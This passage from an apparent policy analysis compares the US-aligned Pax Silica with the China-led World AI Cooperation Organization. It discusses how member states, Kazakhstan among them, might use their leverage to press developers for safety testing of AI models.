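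| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 by August 2026 (ITIF) | 38 by November 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, so far ratified by China |
| What members give | Cooperation on supply chains | Political support for China's plan |
| What members hope to get | Investment, secure supplies, access to American models | Training, technology, a say in AI governance |
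| Safety duties | None apparent | A general aim, with no known duties for developers |

The Chinese organisation may have more potential to write standards because it will have permanent institutions and a decision-making procedure. Its members could ask Chinese developers to test open-weight models for dangerous hacking abilities before release. If Beijing agreed, the rule would protect people far beyond the organisation's members. Pax Silica's members could make a similar request of Washington, and some of them control supplies that American developers need.

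So far, most governments seem to put other goals ahead of safety. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That priority is understandable for a country with few data centres and little access to the best models, but it suggests that many states would use any new leverage to seek access before safety.

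States without frontier developers may be able to bargain with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese agreement three weeks later. If both countries want its support, Kazakhstan can ask each for better terms, including the results of safety tests on the models it uses.
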